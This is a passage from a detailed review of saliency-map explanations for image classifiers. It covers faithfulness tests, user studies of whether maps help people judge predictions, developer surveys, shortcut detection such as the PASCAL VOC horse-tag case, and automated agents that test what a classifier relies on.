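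The questions that *Rethinking Saliency Maps* separates also need different tests. Standard deletion scores track the probability of one label, so they can't show whether a map highlights what distinguishes two labels. The paper therefore proposes four new scores for questions that name an alternative or concern a whole group, such as dogs. One of them measures how the gap between two labels' probabilities changes as the regions that supposedly favour one over the other are removed.

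Iterated integrated attributions, a method that combines gradients from several layers, did best on all four. It came third on an older contrastive score, and Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that the older score is flawed, because the method's maps look focused and contrastive. This argument is weak because it uses the maps' plausibility to decide which test of faithfulness to believe.

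### What a passed test supports

Suppose a developer has a Grad-CAM map with a red patch on a vireo's bill. Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, so the developer can assume that its maps generally depend on the model's weights. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass the tests with scrambled weights and with shuffled labels and still be uninformative for the task. A good deletion score adds evidence that the regions ranked highest mattered to the classifier, but only on average over many pictures and with a certain fill for the deleted regions, so neither result shows whether this particular map reflects the model.

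Test results for one network may not hold for another. Bhusal and colleagues found that training on deliberately altered pictures made gradient maps sparser, but also more likely to change even when the class scores barely did. A developer who retrains a classifier should therefore repeat the tests.

The developer can also test the map of the vireo by covering the bill, using two or three different fills, and then covering patches of the same size elsewhere. If the probability of "Bell's vireo" falls sharply only when the bill is covered, the developer can conclude that the classifier's confidence in this label, for this photograph, depends on something in that region. The result doesn't show whether the classifier is using colour or shape there, or whether the bird is a Bell's vireo. It also doesn't show that the classifier ignores everything else, because two other features could each be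 sufficient when the other is hidden. Only an experiment with people can show whether seeing the map would help a birdwatcher judge the label.

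## Do explanations help ordinary users judge a prediction?

A birdwatcher may like a saliency map, use it to work out how a bird identification app behaves, or use it to reject a wrong label. Researchers have measured all three outcomes, but an explanation that achieves one may not achieve the others. The largest experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used classifiers that are now old, though people still use most of the explanation methods. Most participants were members of the public who signed up through websites that pay for small tasks.

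### Liking the explanation

People generally prefer a model that comes with explanations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. On average, participants said they would choose a model without explanations only if its accuracy were at least 6.2% higher for a low-risk task such as naming birds, or 10.9% higher for a high-risk one such as driving. They rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 after the main task, but lowered this to 3.5 when they learned their scores.

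Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three methods in an experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, another guided backpropagation and the third LIME, all for the same classifier. The groups reported about the same satisfaction with the maps and about the same trust in the classifier. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with the maps, but their later answers were much poorer than that figure suggests.

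Interactive explanations have mostly had this kind of test too. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, 24 people with varied knowledge of birds and machine learning compared static explanations with three interactive versions. One showed details on hovering, one had a slider that hid the less important parts, and one had menus for editing the bird, for example by changing the colour of its wing, and showed how the prediction and explanation changed. Participants preferred hovering to both the static version and the menus. Their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions.

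The menus offered the most but were the hardest to use. Six menus with two options each produce 64 possible birds, and 12 participants found this overwhelming. In 61 of 72 trials, people changed one feature at a time and reset it before trying the next, a sensible way to isolate a cause. Twenty participants found the menus useful for understanding the model's reasoning. But the explanations were mock-ups, and participants only had to name which parts of the bird the explanation marked as most and least important. The study therefore can't show whether editing helps anyone catch a wrong label. The researchers also warn that users might keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believe.

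Two 2026 experiments tested whether people could recognise an object from an explanation. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people looked at a heatmap beside a masked picture and named the object. They then saw the whole picture with its correct label and chose the clearest heatmap. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, 2026), 200 people guessed the object from an explanation and rated their confidence and trust. These tasks favour maps that reveal a recognisable object, so a map that faithfully marks a shortcut could do badly on them.

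### Predicting the model

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people, all with a technical background. Participants had to predict whether a network would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. For every photograph, they saw 12 similar training pictures and the network's result for each. Half also saw LRP saliency maps for these training pictures, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging.

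People who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, against 55.1% for those who did not. The difference is about half a standard deviation, but less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14, so anyone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, although participants had no way of knowing this. Across all groups, people predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections but were much worse at predicting its errors, which users most need to anticipate. They predicted only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

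The maps did change what people noticed. When participants were asked which features the network was sensitive to, parts such as ears and legs made up 83.9% of answers from those who saw maps and 54.6% from those who didn't. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. A saliency map can't mark the brightness or contrast of a whole picture, so it may draw attention away from properties that also affect the result.

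Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 participants and three pairs of labels. In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw one during the test. To check whether simply seeing a coloured map helps, a control group saw maps made without the classifier, which mark whatever stands out in the picture.

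The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of people who studied without maps, averaged over the three sessions. A value of 1 means no benefit.

| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
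| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The researchers had trained the husky classifier to rely on the background. In the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. For the leaves, where the useful features included veins and edges, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. No method helped for the foxes, which the classifier often confused.

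Colin and colleagues suggest an explanation that matches Pazzani and colleagues' objection that a heatmap shows where the important region is but not what about it matters. Users can easily name "snow" once a map marks the background, but a mark on the ears of both foxes doesn't show how the ears differ. Using an automatic measure of visual similarity, Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the regions marked for the two labels looked more alike. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three pairs of labels.

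Kares and colleagues showed participants three pictures of one kind of object with their maps, and asked them to estimate what percentage of such pictures the classifier labelled correctly. The estimates were wrong by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME, and Grad-CAM was significantly better than both other methods. Participants also judged which of six further pictures the classifier would get right. They were wrong about 37% of these pictures with Grad-CAM, 39% with guided backpropagation and 40% with LIME, and Grad-CAM was significantly better only than LIME. Every group saw maps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the methods helped.

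### Deciding whether a label is right

Predicting that a classifier will label a bird "lorikeet" is different from deciding whether the bird is one. HIVE includes two tasks closer to this decision. In the first, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible labels and tried to pick the correct label. The researchers hid the label names so that participants had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

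In HIVE, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps of birds believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. They did better with ProtoPNet, a model that matches parts of the picture to prototypes, believing 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. When people chose among four Grad-CAM maps, they picked the correct label 71.2% of the time if the classifier was right, but only 26.4% if it was wrong, compared with 25% for random guessing. The maps were therefore of almost no use when a person needed to correct the classifier. HIVE had no group without explanations, because a nameless label on its own would give people nothing to judge, so it can't show how many of the wrong predictions people would have believed anyway.

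In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether a classifier's labels were correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. One group got no explanation, which provided the missing comparison. The others also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label (nearest neighbours). One kind of heatmap came from a program that finds the most noticeable object without using any information about the classifier. Another method, extremal perturbation, searches for the areas that best preserve the classifier's confidence when the rest of the picture is hidden.

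| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map from the object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These are the percentages of correct decisions on a deliberately difficult set of pictures. The classifier was wrong about two thirds of them, and half of those errors came from tiny changes that the researchers had made to mislead it. Grad-CAM made almost no difference. Nearest neighbours helped with everyday objects, perhaps because a user can see that a bee-eater doesn't look like three lorikeets. With dog breeds, people did significantly worse when they were shown nearest neighbours or extremal perturbation than when they were shown the confidence alone.

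Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for the ordinary mix of unaltered pictures. They compared people with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the confidence is above a fixed threshold. On everyday objects, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time. Heatmaps raised this to about 87–89%, but the helpful ones included the object finder's maps, so the benefit may not have come from information about the classifier. On dog breeds, the rule scored 81.1%. People who saw the confidence alone or with a heatmap did worse than the rule, and only those shown nearest neighbours did better, at 82.9%.

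### Why a wrong label can become more convincing

For dog breeds, nearest neighbours were the best aid on ordinary pictures and among the worst on difficult ones. One likely reason is that explanations made people more willing to accept any label, right or wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong labels. If 80% of the labels are right, users' accuracy rises by $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ points. If only a third are right, it falls by about 3 points. The explanation would appear to help in the first case, even though overreliance increases equally in both.

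To improve a person's judgment, an explanation has to look more convincing for right labels than for wrong ones. The odds that a label is right, once someone has accepted it, are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If a classifier is right 80% of the time, the odds that a label is right are 4 to 1. In HIVE, participants who saw Grad-CAM explanations for bird images accepted 72.4% of correct labels and 67.2% of wrong ones. At those rates, the odds that an accepted label is right are 4 × 0.724 / 0.672, or about 4.3 to 1, which is a probability of 81%. With ProtoPNet, the probability would be about 85%.

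The second factor is so small partly because saliency maps show support for whichever label the classifier chose. Nguyen and colleagues found that the maps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. On the altered dog pictures, a map might mark part of the body without showing which feature identified the breed. Nearest neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, so a person who can't tell the two apart will see three good matches and accept the wrong label.

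Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, found the same weakness with handwritten numbers. They showed 96 English speakers a classifier's answers for familiar digits and for digits in Kannada, an Indian script, each explained with three nearest neighbours. Participants spotted 77% of the errors in the familiar digits but only 43% in Kannada. Yet they rated the explanations of those errors slightly more helpful for Kannada (3.7 out of 5) than for familiar digits (3.5). Everyone saw explanations, so this experiment doesn't isolate their effect. But Ford and Keane cite earlier work with familiar digits in which people who saw explanations judged the classifier's errors less severely than people who did not.

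People may also accept an explanation without studying it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the decisions of 283 people who used tables of student records, not images, to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, the final choice took less than five seconds. This limits how long they could have spent on the explanation but doesn't show where they looked.

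The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with each of these participants' first choices, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them. People are therefore least likely to pay attention to an explanation when they and the AI make the same mistake.

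When the AI disagreed with people, longer explanations persuaded them without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. Among participants with no AI experience, those who saw a written explanation switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Across all groups, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to a final 72.3%, still slightly below the 73% accuracy of the AI's suggestions.

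### Technical scores and human results

So far, the faithfulness tests in the previous section have not predicted which maps help people. Colin and colleagues compared each method's deletion score with how much it helped participants and found a weak relationship that may even have run in the wrong direction.

Scores for how well a map locates the object were no better at predicting users' judgments. Nguyen and colleagues found that these scores had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with human accuracy for Grad-CAM on everyday objects, and almost none for dog images or for extremal perturbation maps. HIVE's participants were about equally confident in predictions whether or not the map located the object well.

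In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, guided backpropagation did best on four of seven technical scores, including deletion, but Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy best. Guided backpropagation's maps also stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network. Within each method, better deletion scores sometimes went with better estimates, but for LIME, better insertion scores went with worse estimates. These comparisons rest on only 12 kinds of object, so a few unusual ones could account for the results. Even so, technical scores alone are not enough to choose a map for users.

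### Poor tasks, untrained users or the wrong form?

Defenders of explanations can argue that the experiments gave people the wrong tasks. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE had to give finely graded ratings of vague qualities and couldn't see the values that prototype models use to reach their answers. Kim and colleagues had simplified these explanations because people in early trials found the full versions overwhelming. Colin and colleagues, however, object that an experiment should also test a method's complexity. Both objections weaken HIVE's results for prototypes, but they don't explain its poor results for Grad-CAM or those of Nguyen and colleagues.

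None of these participants was using a classifier for a purpose of their own. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier research in which results on substitute tasks failed to predict results on real decisions. The favourable findings, including the large benefit in the husky and wolf task, may therefore not carry over to real use, and the same is true of the unfavourable ones.

The idea that people only need to learn how to read the maps has less support. Kares and colleagues excluded anyone who twice failed questions about the maps, and the rest still misjudged more than a third of the pictures. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers. The five with Grad-CAM scored 68.0%, no better than the public, and the six with nearest neighbours scored 76.7%. These groups are tiny, but their scores give no sign that technical expertise makes heatmaps more useful. In Spillner and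 colleagues' study, people with AI experience followed wrong advice less often than others (32.3% against 40.2%), but also followed right advice slightly less often (47.1% against 51.0%). Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more, judging by the results for familiar and unfamiliar digits.

The best-supported reply is that saliency maps are often the wrong form of explanation. Nearest neighbours worked better than Grad-CAM on everyday objects, and saliency maps failed on the foxes, where people needed to know what differed as well as where. Telling the foxes apart also requires a map that compares the two labels, and Elisha and colleagues warn that users may misread a map made to answer a different question from the one they have.

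Other forms of explanation also have problems. HIVE's participants believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, and Colin and colleagues cite an experiment in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people find the features a model used. Some prototype-based explanations are also wrong about which parts of a picture the model relied on. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) painted over the parts of a picture that several vision transformers identified as evidence. The older models still gave those parts 75–95% of their original credit, which must have come from elsewhere in the picture. In the researchers' own model, which computes each part's contribution from that part alone, the figure was 3%. With one of the older models, even a birdwatcher who knew the species well and compared the matching wings carefully could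 be checking evidence that the classifier had barely used.

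## What do developers use explanations for, and do they find faults that way?

Developers can notice such a mismatch more easily than birdwatchers because they can alter a picture and run the classifier again, and they can retrain it if something is wrong. Many developers say explanations help, but experiments in which people had to find a fault have given much weaker evidence of this.

### What developers report

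*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* reports interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model performed badly on certain inputs, and some hoped explanations would help to "narrow down where things are broken". The others worked at organisations that already used explanations, where engineers mostly checked before release whether the features a model relied on made sense to them or to a subject expert. No interviewee reported using global explanations in a working product. These describe a model's behaviour across many inputs, so they might help to find shortcuts, which are patterns across many pictures.

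Only two of the eight uses the study lists, smile detection and object detection for content moderation, seem to involve images. The others cover areas such as loans, insurance and malicious reviews. In a table of loan applications, "income" is already a named feature, so an engineer can judge at once whether it makes sense, whereas a patch of colour on a photograph has to be interpreted first.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could give several answers to many of the questions.

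| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wanted to understand patterns in the data | 58.8% |
| Wanted to increase trust | 58.8% |
| Wanted to debug a model | 52.9% |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 8.8% |
| Used feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps | 70.6% |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it had rigorous research behind it | 29.4% |
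| Did not test faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Said explanations helped significantly | 44.1% |

A further 32.4% said explanations helped moderately. Of the 34 people, 26 found explanations at least moderately helpful and 15 did not know how to check them, so at least seven were in both groups. These people may be right that explanations helped, but they had no good way to tell. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

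Developers get little guidance from research on which method to choose. The respondents who used feature attribution named 16 techniques, and such techniques can produce quite different maps of the same prediction. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as including a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%.

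### Checking one feature from start to finish

The best-known fault that saliency maps have exposed concerns horses, and it is usually called "Clever Hans", after a horse. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans seemed to understand human language, but he was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them. Machine learning researchers now use the name for a model that relies on a shortcut.

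In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns from across the picture. Both were very accurate on categories such as "horse", so their test results gave no reason to suspect a fault.

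The researchers first computed LRP maps. The maps for the neural network marked the horse and its rider. Some of the maps for the Fisher vector classifier marked the lower left corner of the photograph, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horse pictures. Nobody had noticed this before, although many researchers had used the collection.

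One odd map could be an accident, and nobody can look through thousands. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore built a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which shrinks all the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones. In a simple version of the calculation, the program gives each pair of maps a similarity $w_{ij}$ and computes the eigenvalues of the matrix

$$L = D - W$$

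where $W$ contains the similarities and $D$ has each map's total similarity on its diagonal. If the maps fell into $k$ groups with no similarity between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues would be zero. With real maps, the first few are merely small, and a jump in size after them indicates how many groups there are. Suppose that maps 1 and 2 mark a horse and maps 3 and 4 mark a tag, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump comes after the second value, so there are two groups.

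SpRAy found four groups for the horse pictures. In one, the maps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the remaining two, they marked the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. A developer who looked at the photographs in those two groups could hypothesize that the classifier treats the tag as evidence for "horse".

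This is still only a hypothesis. The map might mark the tag just because it has sharp edges, or the classifier might be responding to something else in that corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the hypothesis by editing the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's support for "horse" fell substantially, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse". This change in label is much stronger evidence than any of the maps, because nothing else in the picture had changed.

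One Ferrari could be a fluke, so a developer would want to repeat the test on many pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" that does this. For the tag it would be

$$P\big(\text{label with tag added} = \text{horse} \;\big|\; \text{label without tag} \neq \text{horse}\big)$$

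If a developer pastes the tag onto 200 pictures that the classifier doesn't label "horse", and it then labels 180 of them "horse", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as relying on a feature if the score is above 0.85, and as sound if it is below 0.1. Another sensible test is to paste different text of the same size into the same corner. If the classifier labels those pictures "horse" too, it is responding to text in general.

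Removing the feature needs more care, because an average can hide the effect. Suppose cutting out the tag lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.9 to 0.4. Only a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, so the average drop over all horse pictures is 0.1, which might look unimportant. The developer should measure the drop on tagged pictures alone and compare it with the drop from cutting out another corner.

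The obvious repair is to crop the tag from the training pictures, but the developer could also paste it onto pictures from every category so that it no longer predicts any one of them. After retraining, the developer has to repeat the insertion test and check the accuracy on horses without tags. Computing and grouping the maps again would also help to show whether the classifier now relies more on another shortcut, such as the wooden hurdles.

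SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound when classifying horses. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of non-square ones. For aeroplanes, these borders were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them as evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this. After the grouping drew their attention to the borders, they changed how the software filled them in, and the network's output changed strongly.

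### Do people notice a shortcut they weren't expecting?

The tag and the blue borders show that maps can lead experts to shortcuts nobody had suspected. These examples can't establish how often this happens, because researchers rarely write papers about shortcuts their maps missed. Measuring the success rate requires planting a fault and seeing whether other people find it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures with every bird in front of the same kind of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could then sort pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Maps from 15 attribution methods did emphasise the background. Their similarity to maps that showed only what the network used in the empty background was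 between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical.

Maps were much less useful for finding another common fault, wrong labels in the training data. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared maps of the same picture from a network trained on it with the right label and one trained on it with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer would have trouble recognising a mislabelled picture from its map.

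In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that this model's maps didn't mark the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Everyone saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the models without them.

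The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues included that comparison and also varied whether people knew what to look for. The researchers planted three shortcuts, one at a time, in X-rays and photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. They first compared the maps by computer. The maps usually marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the model did not. For gradient maps of dogs, the similarity to a map showing only the tag was 0.71 for the model that used the tag and 0.76 for a sound model, though both figures are probably too high because the measure counts matching blank areas as agreement. A developer who saw the tag marked could therefore easily conclude that a sound model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

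The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate models that classify dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5. They warned one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The study tested SmoothGrad maps and two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as "tag", that somebody has specified with example pictures. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much they affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

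| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the shortcut model a point lower than people who saw only predictions, so the maps probably raised some doubts. But their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and a developer who is unsure about a model may still release it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the shortcut model. TCAV requires somebody to think of the tag first, and that person could then test it directly by pasting the tag onto some pictures and measuring how the predictions change.

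Ratings of this kind may also underestimate what people notice. In pilot studies for a later experiment, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022, *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*). A tester might spot the bamboo and still decide the classifier is good enough to sell.

### Looking at pictures and predictions instead

Sixt and colleagues therefore asked people directly which features a model used. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape also correlated with the type of animal, while the background colour was random. A network trained on these pictures was 96.7% accurate.

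The researchers could redraw any picture with a single feature changed, so they knew what the network relied on. Changing the legs changed the label in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9% and background in 2.6%. Although the figures for shape and background are close, changing the shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background moved it up or down at random.

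The main experiment had 240 participants, and the researchers kept the answers of 192 after removing careless ones. The first group saw 50 pictures in five columns, sorted from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, and nothing else. The second group saw counterfactual explanations, which are rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changes until it gets the other label. The third group saw concepts that a program had discovered, each shown as highlighted regions in several pictures. Everyone then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the network, and the table shows how often they were right.

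| Shown | All five features | Legs | Animal's colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures sorted by prediction | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual explanations | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Participants would have scored 50% by guessing, so the concepts were worse than no information. The concepts marked whole regions of the animal, where colour, shape and posture overlap, and many participants could not tell which of these a highlight meant. Saliency maps also mark regions, so they would probably have caused the same difficulty, though this experiment didn't include any.

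Overall, counterfactual explanations did not do significantly better than the sorted pictures. They were much better at revealing the colour bias, a subtle shortcut of the kind developers most need help finding, but worse at showing whether the background mattered. The procedure that generated them also altered the background very slightly, and some participants took this as a sign that the model used it. A counterfactual explanation that changes only what the model uses might therefore do better than both the sorted pictures and the counterfactuals tested.

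Many people who missed the colour bias had expected it to hold without exception. One participant reasoned that colour could not be relevant because there were blue animals of both types. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions too. For example, only about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag. Someone who searches a grid of pictures for a perfect rule will overlook such a shortcut, but counting the labels for each colour would reveal the colour bias.

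The maps in all these experiments came from imperfect methods, and a better map might help. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, using an artificial "oracle" map that revealed the answer. They showed 43 people with machine learning experience two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had been trained on correct labels, and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as trains or buses. After seeing 32 examples, participants had to say which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new pictures.

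People without maps were right 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for people who saw the oracle map on both the examples and the new pictures, but this difference was not statistically significant. With SmoothGrad, people were right 80.0% of the time when they saw its maps only on the examples, and 48.9% when they saw them on the new pictures too. Neither SmoothGrad result was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each of the seven groups had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. It therefore doesn't prove that ideal maps are useless, though it does suggest that even a map with the answer built in isn't self-explanatory.

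Participants also described how the models differed. Of those with oracle maps, 41.7% mentioned that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real ones. The oracle maps drew attention to the fault, but people who had them did not make significantly better choices. In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change the label. Pictures that the model had labelled as containing no train or bus kept that label when blurred. Of the people without maps, 83.3% described this rule, but only 12.5% of those with real maps did. Im and colleagues suggest that people who study each map closely may miss patterns that are visible in the predictions alone.

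### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

In the horse example, people did the two hardest steps themselves, guessing what the maps had in common and deciding how to test the guess. A language model that can also look at pictures may be able to do both. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a program, called SAIA. It uses only the score the classifier returns for each picture and has no access to the classifier's internals.

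SAIA starts with the pictures that score highest for a label and looks for a feature they share. It tests this hypothesis by generating or editing pictures, for example by changing the colour of a suit, and revises it based on the scores. To check its conclusion, it generates new pictures with and without the feature, and starts another round if those with the feature don't score clearly higher. In one case, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears best in educational settings. The new pictures did not support this, and SAIA found that high scores were associated with a child playing with the bear. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

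To check these conclusions, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted preferences, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when the bird isn't on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of an earlier agent that did not check its own conclusions. A second language model compared both agents' descriptions with the planted preference and chose SAIA's about 60% of the time when that preference was strong.

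SAIA did better when a model needed two features together, such as a bench that is both wooden and on a beach. It identified both features in four of five such models. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A developer relying on that report would fix one shortcut and leave the other. SAIA ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so a newer agent might search more thoroughly.

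Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two widely used models. CLIP, which matches pictures with phrases, scored "teacher" higher when the background was a classroom. YOLOv8, which locates objects in street scenes, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. SAIA does not determine whether these are faults, so developers must judge that from how the model will be used. A classroom is reasonable evidence for a teacher in a photo archive, but a car that detects pedestrians less reliably away from crosswalks is dangerous.

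*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the words of a prompt for an image generator until the classifier gives the resulting pictures a high probability for one label. A language model then reads captions of 50 such pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to look for. The method requires access to the classifier's gradients but not to its training pictures, so it may help a developer who has only received the finished model. Finding the words takes about ten minutes per label.

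The researchers used the words to repair two classifiers. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, the task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and few of the blond people were men. The words that DEXTER found for each label helped to sort the pictures into groups, and the researchers then retrained the classifier with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error:

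$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_g$ for its average error on group $g$. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.7% to 91.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.7%. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 62.6% to 90.5%. The same training method did about as well with groups that people had labelled, reaching 90.0% and 89.9%, so DEXTER's contribution was to find useful groups without those labels. The improvement on real pictures is better evidence for DEXTER's explanations than the average rating of 4.0 out of 5 that people gave its reports. The raters already knew about the biases and could have rewarded a report for sounding plausible.

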